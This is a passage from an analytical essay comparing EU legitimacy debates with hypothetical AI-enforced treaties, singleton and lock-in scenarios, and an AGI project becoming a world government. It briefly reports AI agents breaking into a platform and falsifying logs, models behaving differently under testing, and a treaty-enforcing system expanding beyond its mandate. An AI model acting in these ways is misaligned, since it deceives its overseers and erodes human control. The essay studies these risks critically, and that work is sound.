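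Cheneval and Schimmelfennig acknowledge this gap, noting that Estonian is an official language of the Union while Catalan, with far more speakers, is not. They reply that the Union protects members of minorities as individuals, through voting rights and laws against discrimination, and that it was never meant to redraw borders around ethnic groups. That limit is sensible given Europe's history of wars over borders, but their reply does not show that Catalans have as much control over European law as Danes. Nicolaïdis allows that a state may contain several peoples, but she does not say who would decide which groups count as peoples.

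### An Irish second vote

Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in 2009, after the other governments had promised to keep one commissioner per country. The second vote was probably legitimate by Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principles, because the Irish people had the final word both times and their government had to ask them. The principles also do not limit how often a government may put a question to its people.

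Under Bellamy's conditions, what happened between the votes matters more. Irish voters contested an agreement and 26 other governments changed how it would work, which comes close to his ideal of peoples bargaining as equals. But the Irish government had closed its National Forum on Europe in the meantime, which made it harder for citizens to question what ministers had agreed. The second Nice vote in 2002 does worse by his standard, because the declarations on neutrality did not change the treaty.

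### Greece and its creditors

In July 2015 Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms. Ten days later, while the banks were shut, the Greek parliament approved measures from a harsher programme. Bellamy had argued in 2013 that rescue conditions and new budget rules were turning the eurozone into a system in which creditor states dominated debtors. Nicolaïdis had similarly warned of "soft domination" by powerful members.

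Bellamy's account faces a difficulty because the creditors were peoples too, and forcing them to lend would also have been domination. He suggests that the crisis might justify generous temporary transfers to keep every member able to govern itself, but he does not say how to obtain the lenders' consent. His conditions seem to favour rules agreed before anyone knows who will need help. Governments could have settled in advance how a eurozone country may default and which national laws lenders may never ask it to change.

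Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principles lead to a less definite answer. Greece had agreed to the euro and was free to leave the Union, so its treatment passes the formal test of entry and exit. Its treatment looks harder to justify under the principle about the least advantaged people, since the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter in the crisis. But that principle does not require the Union to make up for a country's own bad policies, and Greece was not the poorest member. Their evidence that the Union satisfied this principle also came from the good years before 2007. They cited Latvia, whose growth had peaked at 11% a year, but its economy shrank by about a seventh in 2009.

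### A Hungarian veto avoided

In December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to freeze Russian assets by qualified majority, which avoided a Hungarian veto. The freeze fails Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principles whether it counts as foreign policy or economic policy. If it was foreign policy, it bypassed a veto that was part of the system Hungary had agreed to. If it was economic policy, Hungary had no right to block it, but citizens should have had an equal say through the European Parliament. The governments used the majority rule from ordinary lawmaking but gave Parliament no vote.

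Bellamy's view is harder to apply. Avoiding a veto that every member had accepted weakens equality between states, but Hungary's repeated threats gave it the kind of power over others that republicans distrust. Under his first condition, a government can claim an equal voice only if it represents its people through fair democratic procedures. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary had become a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". If that was right, the government had a weaker claim to use the veto on behalf of the Hungarian people. However, the governments that wanted to get around the veto could not fairly judge that, and Slovakia also voted against the freeze.

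The freeze is easiest to criticise for being open-ended, because a majority of peoples could turn against it and still fail to end it. If it had lapsed each year unless a qualified majority renewed it, Hungary could not have ended it alone, and it would have remained open to challenge.

### Judging the steps or the result

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig judge the Union's founding and growth mainly step by step. The Union satisfies their first principle if each people agreed to join and approved every change to the basic rules, even if an earlier treaty had made it ruinous to refuse a later one. Their other principles apply to the Union as it now stands, but only to one feature at a time. Only the right to leave lets a people judge the Union as a whole, and using that right means giving up membership entirely.

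Bellamy asks whether a series of agreements between governments can stay legitimate when "successive agreements" keep strengthening the common institutions. His answer depends on whether each people can still control a government that is able to act on that people's wishes. A eurozone country can fail this test even if its parliament lawfully ratified every treaty. But a people can pass it without having chosen the political order it lives under. Conversely, if every country voted by a large majority to create a federal state, Europeans would have chosen the result, but Bellamy would still doubt that it could represent them.

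Nicolaïdis asks at what point the Union would become a state but does not specify one. Her demand for reversible consent is more useful here, because she insists that members be able to leave in practice as well as in law. By that standard, a Dane's acceptance of the Union counts for more than a Greek's, since Denmark has its own currency and could leave without first endangering its citizens' savings.

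## How AI-enforced agreements could add up to global authority

The idea that authority above states could grow one practical task at a time is older than the European institutions and was first meant for the whole world. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought governments would never accept a world federation, because they would have to give up their sovereignty all at once. But they might let one international agency run air traffic and another fight epidemics. As people came to rely on these agencies, governments would have more to lose by fighting. Mitrany did not want the agencies to merge into a state. He later criticised the European Economic Community because he feared it would become a state and compete with others as its members had once competed with each other.

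In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years. In his account, weapons become more destructive, and people and states keep struggling until others recognise them as equals. States first accept common rules, then defend one another, and finally create an authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force. Member states could keep their own armies and cultures. Wendt thought a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify as a world state.

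Neither account easily explains why rival states would give up the means to fight. A country can share control of air traffic without risking its survival, but if it scraps its missiles, it has to trust its rivals to scrap theirs.

### Why rivals cannot trust each other's promises

James Fearon, an American political scientist, argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a region worth 100. War would cost each country 10, and each has an even chance of winning the whole region. On average, each would gain 40 from a war after subtracting its costs, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

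Now suppose one country is growing faster and will soon have an 80% chance of winning. It could then expect 70 from a war, so it would accept no less, leaving its rival with at most 30. The rival would do better to fight now for an expected 40. The rising country could promise to take only 55 permanently, which would leave both better off than war. But its rival knows that the rising country would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger.

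Within a country, courts and police solve this problem by enforcing contracts, but nobody enforces agreements between rival nuclear powers. Some researchers think AI could, because an AI system might stick to the agreed terms after the balance of power had shifted, when a government would be tempted to break them.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas and a co-author, proposes a fairly modest version of this idea. States would build AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, such as planning military supplies, and that follow orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If a treaty protected foreign power grids and an officer told an agent to shut one down, the agent would refuse. The officer's government would still direct everything else the agent did.

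The paper describes two advantages for states of building a limit into the agents. It would reduce the need for inspections, which can reveal military secrets. It could also keep agents from breaking treaties on their own. An agent that was loyal to its government but ignored the law might do this without being told to, and other countries could not tell whether the government had ordered it.

In one possible design, an agent would go through these steps before acting:

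1. It looks for treaty provisions that the order, or its own plan, might breach.
2. It works out the plausible readings of those provisions.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach.
5. It refuses if the risk is above an acceptable level, which the treaty or the tribunal may set.

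Each state's agents would therefore interpret the treaty for themselves. By default they would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Their readings would govern their own conduct but would not bind other states. Because agents might favour their own country, governments could add special rules of interpretation or a tribunal. Maas and his co-author think the plan would work best if independent human experts kept the final say.

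A treaty could still come to mean something its drafters had not expected. Under the Vienna rules, interpreters consider how states have applied a treaty and prefer readings that make it effective. The European Court of Justice also relied on the Treaty of Rome's purpose when it ruled in 1963 that companies could enforce the treaty. A single AI agent might make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and if these counted as state practice, they would guide other agents. The article presents this as a possible, though contentious, defence against people who plant false legal material online. Treating the decisions this way could also let them gradually change what a treaty required without any minister reviewing them.

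Much of the technology is unproven, and the authors consider today's agents too brittle for the job. AI-written submissions to a 2025 international law competition earned average to superior scores, but the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law without using it. An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why it reached a conclusion. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In addition, a government would need a way to check that its rival had deployed the agreed version.

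Even a perfect AI agent would restrain only itself, so a government could give the forbidden job to human officers. The scheme would restrict states more as they handed more work to AI. It would not create supranational authority on its own, because every agent would still belong to a state.

### Whether small agreements lead to a permanent one

In 2026, some writers on AI made the bolder argument that rival powers could hand their weapons to a common AI system that followed agreed rules. They could do this gradually, without one grand bargain, because each small agreement would make a broader one more attractive. The system would eventually become a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that could prevent threats to its own supremacy.

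The argument begins with Fearon's point that rivals can nearly always find a deal they prefer to war. That point is mostly sound, though a leader may benefit from a war that harms citizens. But rivals can also choose an armed peace. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for more than forty years without giving up their arsenals. An armed peace is expensive and dangerous, but it leaves each side able to resist a settlement that turns out badly.

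The next premise is that AI systems could build an enforcer both sides trust. Engineers cannot yet tell how a model will behave by inspecting its internal workings, and a system that two rivals trained together could contain hidden sabotage. Defenders reply that the checks only have to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. That seems reasonable for a limit on data centres, where a state that misses some cheating falls behind but survives. It is less reassuring for control of weapons, where a state might not survive one failure. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The argument is about later systems, which would have to be far more reliable.

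Supporters also expect leaders to trust the enforcer because AI will already be running their armies and economies. Leaders may well come to depend on AI, but that would not show that their trust was justified, especially if the system recommending the deal would also help enforce it. Citizens have a further reason to worry, since supporters concede that leaders could permanently divide power among themselves if the AI systems were loyal to them personally.

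Being able to agree doesn't mean that states would rather settle matters for ever than leave them open to challenge, which is the argument's last premise. Suppose two countries share something worth 100, and each expects to be strong enough to claim 60 of it in ten years. If staying armed until then would reduce each country's gain by 5, each would want at least 55 in a permanent settlement, and there isn't enough to give both that much. If staying armed would reduce each country's gain by 15, each would accept 45 and they could settle. So small agreements lead to a permanent one only if the losses from rivalry outweigh both sides' optimism. AI could reduce that optimism through better forecasts, or increase it by giving each side hope of a breakthrough.

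### Constitutions that do not wear out

A settlement of this kind might last much longer than any human institution. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Human institutions drift from their founding aims because their members die, forget and have other goals. An AI institution could store its founding values as a digital mind that judges new cases, with copies in many places. If it was unsure what to do, it could start several copies in their original state, brief them differently and compare their answers. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They claim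 only that this is feasible, and they assume that engineers will have learned to make AI pursue the intended goals.

Such a system could prevent some of the growth that surprised European governments. A court that always interpreted the treaty as those governments meant it in 1957 might never have let companies enforce it. But such a system would also preserve the founders' mistakes. The founders could avoid this by naming people who may change the rules, since an institution can accept amendments while resisting every other influence. They would have to think of this at the start, which is less likely if they believe they are signing a narrow technical agreement.

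### A research project that becomes a government

World authority could also come from a single AI project, without any treaty between rivals. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how. Whoever first builds AGI must decide what rules it will follow, and the project's board would probably keep the final say for itself. If the AGI then sped up AI research enough, the project could become able to disarm every other power. Its board would then be a world government in practice, even if it chose to hand power back.

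Forethought says the likelihood of this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much one project can do without outsiders, all of which are unknown. People outside the project would not have agreed to any step, so this would be closer to conquest than to unchosen consolidation. A project that many governments founded by treaty would fit unchosen consolidation better, because they could lawfully create a research body that became a ruler without their intending it.

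The note tentatively favours a project run by several democracies, with fixed and weighted votes. The votes would be fixed because, if they followed population, a country could use AGI to create digital citizens and outvote the others. The arrangement would also be explicitly temporary, like that of the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under interim rules in 1964 and received permanent ones in 1973. Intelsat is an imperfect precedent because its managers could not have overpowered members who insisted on new rules, whereas a board with far superior AI might. An expiry date would be much more useful if the AI were built to comply with it.

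### How such agreements would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how major weapons and environmental treaties can end and found that none set criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how one state can leave before the treaty's purpose has been achieved. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired. This record counts against the idea that arms agreements that start small naturally grow, although a supporter of that idea could answer that none of these treaties had an AI enforcer.

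Finke's own proposal is a five-year agreement between the NATO members and China to limit the computing power used to train an AI model. Governments would set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for safely raising the limit, and the members would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

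He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up, members would still have time to respond. The period is short compared with those of most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites.

Four months may be enough for a country that wants to resume training AI, but it would help much less under an arms treaty, because a country that had scrapped its missiles might need years to rebuild them. An AI system that followed a treaty faithfully would also follow the treaty's exit clause, but an easy exit makes promises less credible. Maas and his co-author suggest that treaty-following agents could make some commitments "nearly irrevocable", such as a promise to share the benefits of AI. That would reassure the countries due a share, but it would also bind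 later voters in the country that made the promise.

### From monitoring computers to limiting arms

In a hypothetical example of how these pieces might fit together, several major powers first agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model.

| Step | What governments decide | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | AI inspectors will check large data centres for training above the cap | What would allow the cap to end |
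| 2. Agents | All government agents will refuse orders that breach the cap | Whether agents may later refuse orders on other subjects |
| 3. Interpretation | A shared AI system will settle disagreements between agents | Who can overrule the system |
| 4. Conduct | Agents may not attack power grids or nuclear command systems | How closely the system may watch armed forces |
| 5. Arms limits | Members will scrap some missiles, and the system may disable any above the limit | Whether a state should still be able to resist the system |

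Each step solves a problem that the previous one left. After the first step, a ministry might evade the cap by having its agents split a large training run between several sites. Governments respond by binding every agent they use, since a rule for one department would only move the work to another. Agents from different countries then disagree about what counts as a single training run, so governments create a shared interpreter. Inspectors also cannot tell civilian research from preparation for a cyberattack, so governments set rules on what agents may do. Once the danger of cyberattacks has fallen, large missile forces look like an unnecessary expense.

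Every government could freely sign all five agreements and every parliament could ratify them, but nobody would have voted on whether one system should watch the world's computers, interpret its own rules and disarm states that broke them. This would be unchosen consolidation, even if each step had made the world safer.

Opting out becomes riskier as the agreements accumulate. A state that refuses the first agreement keeps everything it had, but one that leaves after the fifth has fewer missiles and may face rivals who can rearm faster. The third step probably matters most. Until then, a government can correct its own agents if it thinks they have misread the treaty, but afterwards a system outside every state decides what the rules mean. Governments could avoid this by limiting the shared system to giving advice, or by leaving the final decision to human judges. They could also stop after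 monitoring, because a problem with one agreement does not force anyone to sign the next.

### The position in November 2026

Governments have not taken even the first of these steps. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

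Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel might cover an agent that broke into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive AI governance. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

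Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for keeping AI under human control, so it is unclear whether China considers itself bound by Bessent's version. That version would go further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

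At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two countries are still arguing over advanced chips, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

All of these are talks or voluntary understandings. AI systems enforce none of them, and no government appears to have signed a treaty that AI would enforce. If the Shenzhen understanding holds, it would also rule out the part of the invented sequence in which a shared system disables a country's missiles on its own, because that would be a major military action taken without a human. Governments would have to give up the Shenzhen rule before they could build such a system. The rule would still allow an agent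 that refuses unlawful orders, since humans would still decide on every attack.

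## Where the European comparison holds and where it fails

The worry that AI-enforced agreements could build an authority nobody chose depends on an argument from analogy:

1. In Europe, certain causes let common authority grow beyond what people had agreed to.
2. AI-enforced agreements would share those causes.
3. So they would have the same problem of legitimacy.

An argument like this can fail even if both premises are true, because two institutions can share a flaw while only one has a safeguard that stops the flaw from causing harm.

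Not everyone accepts the first premise either. In *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) complains that scholars pay too much attention to exceptional cases of spillover, such as sex discrimination law and the rulings on direct effect and primacy. He is probably right that most European law came from ordinary bargaining. But a few exceptions can matter a lot, because direct effect changed what the rest of the treaty meant for anyone who went to court.

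### Causes the two cases might share

Governments that capped the computing power used to train AI would almost certainly leave a gap, much as the euro's founders did by omitting common bank supervision. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models each year even if everyone obeyed it. Governments would have to lower the cap, regulate something else as well, or accept that the agreement was failing. They would feel strong pressure to repair the agreement only if abandoning it looked worse. European governments refused common coal quotas in 1959 because they could manage without them, and governments have let several arms treaties end without replacing them.

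The European Commission controls the agenda for most European laws, and similar expert control seems likely in a global authority. An AI system that inspected data centres would know more than any minister about how states were evading the rules, so governments would probably ask it to propose changes. It could affect the outcome even without ambitions of its own, because ministers can't debate problems or remedies they don't know about. They could ask a rival AI system for a second opinion, but two systems trained on similar data might miss the same things.

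States' fallback options would worsen mainly in the later agreements, once they had given up weapons they could not quickly replace. But *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a way to put pressure on countries much earlier. Middle powers could admit foreign AI agents to their markets only if the agents met certain standards. A country that had signed nothing would then have to choose between meeting those standards and losing trade. Norway follows single-market law for roughly the same reason.

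Widening by interpretation would be the easiest cause to prevent, since governments could ask engineers to build an interpreter that keeps to the drafters' intentions. But they might not want one. If a treaty limited "training runs" and engineers then found a way to improve models after training, a literal interpreter would not apply the limit to the new method. Governments could amend the treaty every time this happened, but letting the system extend the rule by analogy would be much less work.

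The second premise therefore looks plausible for agreements that create a shared interpreter or limit weapons. It is weak for agreements to talk or to let inspectors into data centres, because a state could leave those without losing much.

### Six differences

All six differences below would make an unchosen global authority worse than a European one, but they vary in how they would affect its chances of arising.

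| Difference | European Union | AI-enforced agreements | Effect on the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | National courts and officials apply the rules | AI systems might apply them directly | Lower, if governments see it coming |
| Speed | Decades | Perhaps months | Higher, because opponents have less time |
| Members | Democracies that applied to join | Autocracies and great powers as well | Lower |
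| Subject | Markets first | Armed force | Lower |
| Surroundings | Many states outside | Perhaps none | Little effect |
| Understanding | People can follow the officials' reasoning | Perhaps nobody could follow the system's | Little effect |

### When France and Germany broke the rules

In 1997, largely because Germany insisted, the Union's members agreed that euro countries with budget deficits above 3% of national output could face fines. By 2003 Germany and France both had deficits of around 4%. That November the Commission asked finance ministers to move the two countries a step closer to a fine. The Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Spain voted in favour, but they fell short of a qualified majority, and the ministers suspended the procedure.

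The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedure but held that it could not annul their failure to approve the Commission's proposals. Neither country ever paid a fine, and in 2005 the governments made the rules more flexible.

This was unfair to Portugal, which had broken the same limit earlier and cut its budget in response. But it also let two governments refuse a rule they thought was harming them, and their refusal led to a different rule. Germany's economy was shrinking slightly in 2003, so deep cuts might well have shrunk it further.

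France and Germany could refuse because the Union could not act without the ministers. Moravcsik points out that the Union leaves national administrations to carry out nearly all its rules, and that it employed about one-fortieth as many people as the US federal government employed civilians. Germany's constitutional court relied on the Union's dependence on national institutions in its 2020 ruling on bond-buying.

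An AI system that automatically shut down data centres, or disabled missiles above a limit, would act without a vote by ministers. It would treat France and Portugal alike, which would be an improvement. But a government that thought the rule had become harmful could no longer delay enforcement while arguing for a change.

Human officials can also slow down a bad rule. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that AI agents loyal only to their government would break treaties more readily than people, who may have moral objections, leak to the press or fear prosecution. The same objections and fears can lead people to resist enforcing a treaty that has started to do harm, but an AI enforcer would not have them.

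Governments could keep some ability to refuse by letting a qualified majority suspend enforcement for a fixed period. If they could not agree on that, many would probably refuse to sign, which would also prevent the problem.

### Months instead of decades

Thirty-five years passed between the signing of the Treaty of Rome and the Maastricht Treaty. Each member held several national elections in that time, though few campaigns dealt with Europe. Opponents also needed time to organise. Critics of Maastricht founded the UK Independence Party in 1993, and Britain voted to leave the Union 23 years later.

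If progress in AI forced governments to revise an agreement every few months, several revisions could take effect between two elections. Ratification would slow these revisions, since parliaments seldom approve a treaty within weeks. But governments in a hurry look for procedures that avoid parliaments, as the Council did with Article 122. A shared interpreter could also change what the agreement required without a new treaty, as fast as new cases arrived. By comparison, the Court of Justice took more than a year to extend its ruling on direct effect to the primacy of European law.

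### Which states join and what they share

The Community did not admit every state that wanted to join. It froze most of its association agreement with Greece after the military coup of 1967. Spain asked for talks in 1962, under Franco's dictatorship, but joined only in 1986, as a democracy. Since 1993 applicants have had to show that they have stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and a working market economy. A government's signature on a European treaty was therefore some evidence that its citizens consented, if only because they could vote the government out.

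An agreement to control dangerous AI would be of little use without China, whose citizens can't elect a government that promises to leave it. Bellamy thinks every member of a legitimate union must be a representative democracy, and by that standard the agreement would be illegitimate from the start. This seems too strict for a narrow arms treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, and those treaties were worth having even though Soviet citizens had no free vote. But the objection becomes stronger as an agreement covers more. If it came to control what ordinary people could do with their computers, citizens of an autocracy would have had no say at any step and no way to vote to leave.

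*Treaty-Following AI* argues that treaties have a better claim to guide AI agents than rules written by a private company or a single state, because governments with public authority negotiated and consented to them. That is true, but having a better claim than such rules is a low standard.

Moravcsik judges the Union favourably against the practice of real democracies, but he doubts that other international bodies would pass the same test as easily. His verdict depends on member states remaining influential, democratic and competent, and he says that many governments, particularly in the developing world, may not meet those conditions.

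A body that controlled weapons would find it much harder to pass his test. Democracies let independent officials set interest rates but normally keep their armies under elected leaders, so their practice doesn't support giving an independent body authority over armed force. He could defend the Union partly because, in his words, it "does not tax, spend, implement, or coerce".

That description was roughly right in 2004, but he was too confident that it would last. He saw no realistic prospect that the Union would get police, armed forces or serious powers of investigation. The Union has since approved its own corps of border guards, and a European prosecutor has investigated fraud against its budget since 2021. It still has no army, and national governments have kept close control of their forces since the French rejected a common army in 1954.

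Because a global version of the Community would deal with arms, it is less likely to develop, and its mistakes would be more dangerous. When the Community set farm prices too high, it wasted money, but a failed arms agreement could leave a disarmed state defenceless against its rivals.

### Having somewhere else to go

Greenland entered the Community with Denmark in 1973. In 1982 about 53% of its voters chose to leave, mainly to regain control of their fishing waters, and it left in 1985. It could do this because it remained part of Denmark and could sell its fish to the Community without tariffs in return for letting Community boats fish in its waters.

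A state that leaves the Union can find trading partners and allies outside it. Members can also compare themselves with non-members. Swedes can look at Norway when they argue about membership, and economists estimate the cost of Brexit partly by comparing Britain with similar countries.

If nearly every state joined one AI-enforced agreement, a state that left would face all the others. Citizens who suspected that the agreement was making them poorer or less free would have no independent country to compare with their own. These problems would take time to develop, because an agreement between two or three powers would leave most of the world outside. But even a small agreement might leave outsiders with none of the leading AI companies or chip makers.

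### Whether people could follow the reasoning

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens can judge an official's reasons only if they can understand them. Few voters can follow the European Central Bank's models, but economists and judges can. When the German court demanded an explanation in 2020, members of the Bundestag could read the documents and decide whether they were satisfied.

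He distinguishes reasoning that people have not been able to inspect from reasoning that they could not follow even if they inspected all of it. When a company keeps its algorithm secret, better tools or a court order might solve the problem, but publishing a system's reasoning would not help if no human could follow it.

To see what this would do to ordinary checks on power, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited job such as verifying a treaty. People can override it and must renew its authority regularly. He even assumes that it tries to do its job properly. He then looks at three ways to hold an institution to account:

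- publishing its reasons;
- making it answer questions;
- penalising or replacing those responsible.

These checks can work separately for a central bank. If its reasoning is obscure, legislators can still question its governor, and if the answers are poor, they can appoint someone else next time. With the imagined system, all three checks fail together if overseers can't tell whether the system is doing well.

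Rost also describes how the system's limited job would expand. Legislatures see it perform well and give it more to do. In a crisis it goes beyond its mandate, and governments approve this afterwards because it worked. Problems also extend beyond its mandate. He says each new grant of power by a legislature may be democratic, but together they can still erode the authority of the governments below. That is close to unchosen consolidation, and it would happen even if the system never sought power.

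One possible defence comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. Patients trust surgeons on this basis without understanding the operation. Rost replies that people would still need an independent way to judge the authority's record, and a vastly more capable system could influence the measures they used. The record of a system meant to prevent war would be especially hard to judge. If ten years passed without a war, nobody could easily tell whether the system was the reason.

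An obvious objection is that Rost builds his conclusion into the example by describing a mind beyond human understanding and then finding that humans can't supervise it. He answers that his tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. This shows that institutions can pass the tests, but it doesn't show that a treaty enforcer would have to be so much cleverer than people. Counting missiles, for example, doesn't require that. Governments could choose a weaker system whose work humans can check, though they would be tempted to upgrade it if a rival used a stronger one to cheat.

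### Countries that walk out

States have recently been leaving global bodies more than strengthening them. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations* (2026) quotes the State Department's complaint that these bodies were wasteful, poorly run or "a threat to our nation's sovereignty". ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports that in September the United States also left a Council of Europe group that monitors corruption, which only Russia and Belarus had left before.

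In January, Trump ordered the United States to leave the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Pulver notes in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties* that the convention's members had promised to count their greenhouse gas emissions and set up national climate programmes. A president could abandon those obligations with a memo, whereas Britain needed four and a half years to stop following most European rules.

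These exits are good evidence that most global bodies have no ratchet like the Union's. They also suggest that a great power that fears losing control to an international body will leave early, while leaving is still easy. But none of these bodies held the country's weapons or ran its computers, so the exits are weak evidence about whether the country could leave one that did. And a government that leaves bodies it cannot control might still join one it expects to dominate.

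### A constitution put to the vote as a whole

An authority above states does not have to grow gradually. In 1787 the Congress of the thirteen American states called a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising their existing agreement, which the states could change only unanimously. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and proposed that it take effect once special conventions in nine states had approved it.

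Newspapers printed the whole text of the US Constitution, and supporters and opponents argued over it for months. The result was uncertain. Massachusetts approved the Constitution by 187 votes to 168, Virginia by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. North Carolina refused to ratify it in 1788 and joined in November 1789, after Congress had proposed a bill of rights. Most adults, including women and enslaved people, had no vote. But those who did could accept or reject the entire design, including a common army, a choice that Europeans as a whole never had.

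The Americans still made the alternative to joining worse. Under the old rule, any state could have preserved the existing system by refusing to change it, but under the new one a state that refused could find itself alone. Rhode Island's voters rejected the Constitution in 1788 by more than ten to one, although most supporters boycotted the vote. In May 1790 the US Senate voted to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and later that month the state's convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

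Approving the whole text also left open how far federal power would reach. In 1788 an opponent writing as "Brutus" warned that federal judges would gradually extend the national government's authority. In 1819 the Supreme Court held that Congress could create a national bank, although the Constitution did not mention one. In 1869, after the Civil War, it ruled that a state could not leave the Union on its own. In 1942 it held that Congress's power over trade between the states covered wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

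The American case suggests that governments could put a complete design for AI enforcement to a vote, perhaps before creating a shared interpreter. Voters might well reject it, as French and Dutch voters rejected the European Constitution in 2005. If they approved it, they would still need a right to leave and a way to control how it was later interpreted, because the vote could cover only the text in front of them.

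### A world court that one country stopped

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the closest global parallel to the Court of Justice. Before the WTO began work in 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Under WTO rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Governments also created an Appellate Body of seven people to hear appeals on points of law.

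The United States came to believe that these seven were making law. The *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), from the US trade representative's office (USTR), accused the body of adding to American obligations and ruling on issues it had no authority to address. USTR's announcement of the report (2020) said that "persistent overreaching" had increased the body's power at the expense of WTO members. European governments could have made much the same complaint about the 1963 ruling on direct effect, which half of them had opposed.

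The outcome at the WTO was very different. Members of its Appellate Body served fixed terms, and every government had to accept their replacements. The United States refused to approve any, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 governments proposed in November 2026 to start filling the vacancies. The United States blocked the proposal, as it had the previous 101.

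A single government could not easily stop the Court of Justice by blocking appointments. The Union's governments must agree on its judges too, but a judge whose term has ended stays in office until a successor arrives. National courts also apply European law every day, whereas trade rulings depend on the losing government to change its own policy.

The American refusal stopped the body from widening the rules, but it also harmed other countries. A government that loses a dispute can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that no longer functions. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports 25 such appeals. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, insists that the system still works, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members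 have kept bringing new cases. Many members have also agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. By September 2026 that arrangement, which the United States has not joined, covered 62 members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

The WTO case counts against the idea that a global court will keep widening its powers once governments have created it. But the United States could stop the WTO's court by blocking the appointment of new judges, and a government that objected to a shared AI interpreter's readings would have no appointment to block. Governments could write a similar check into the treaty by making the system's authority lapse unless they renewed it. If renewal needed unanimity, any member could shut the system down or demand favours for keeping it running, as Hungary could with the sanctions on Russia. If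 renewal needed only a qualified majority, a state that had given up its missiles could be outvoted and bound for another term.
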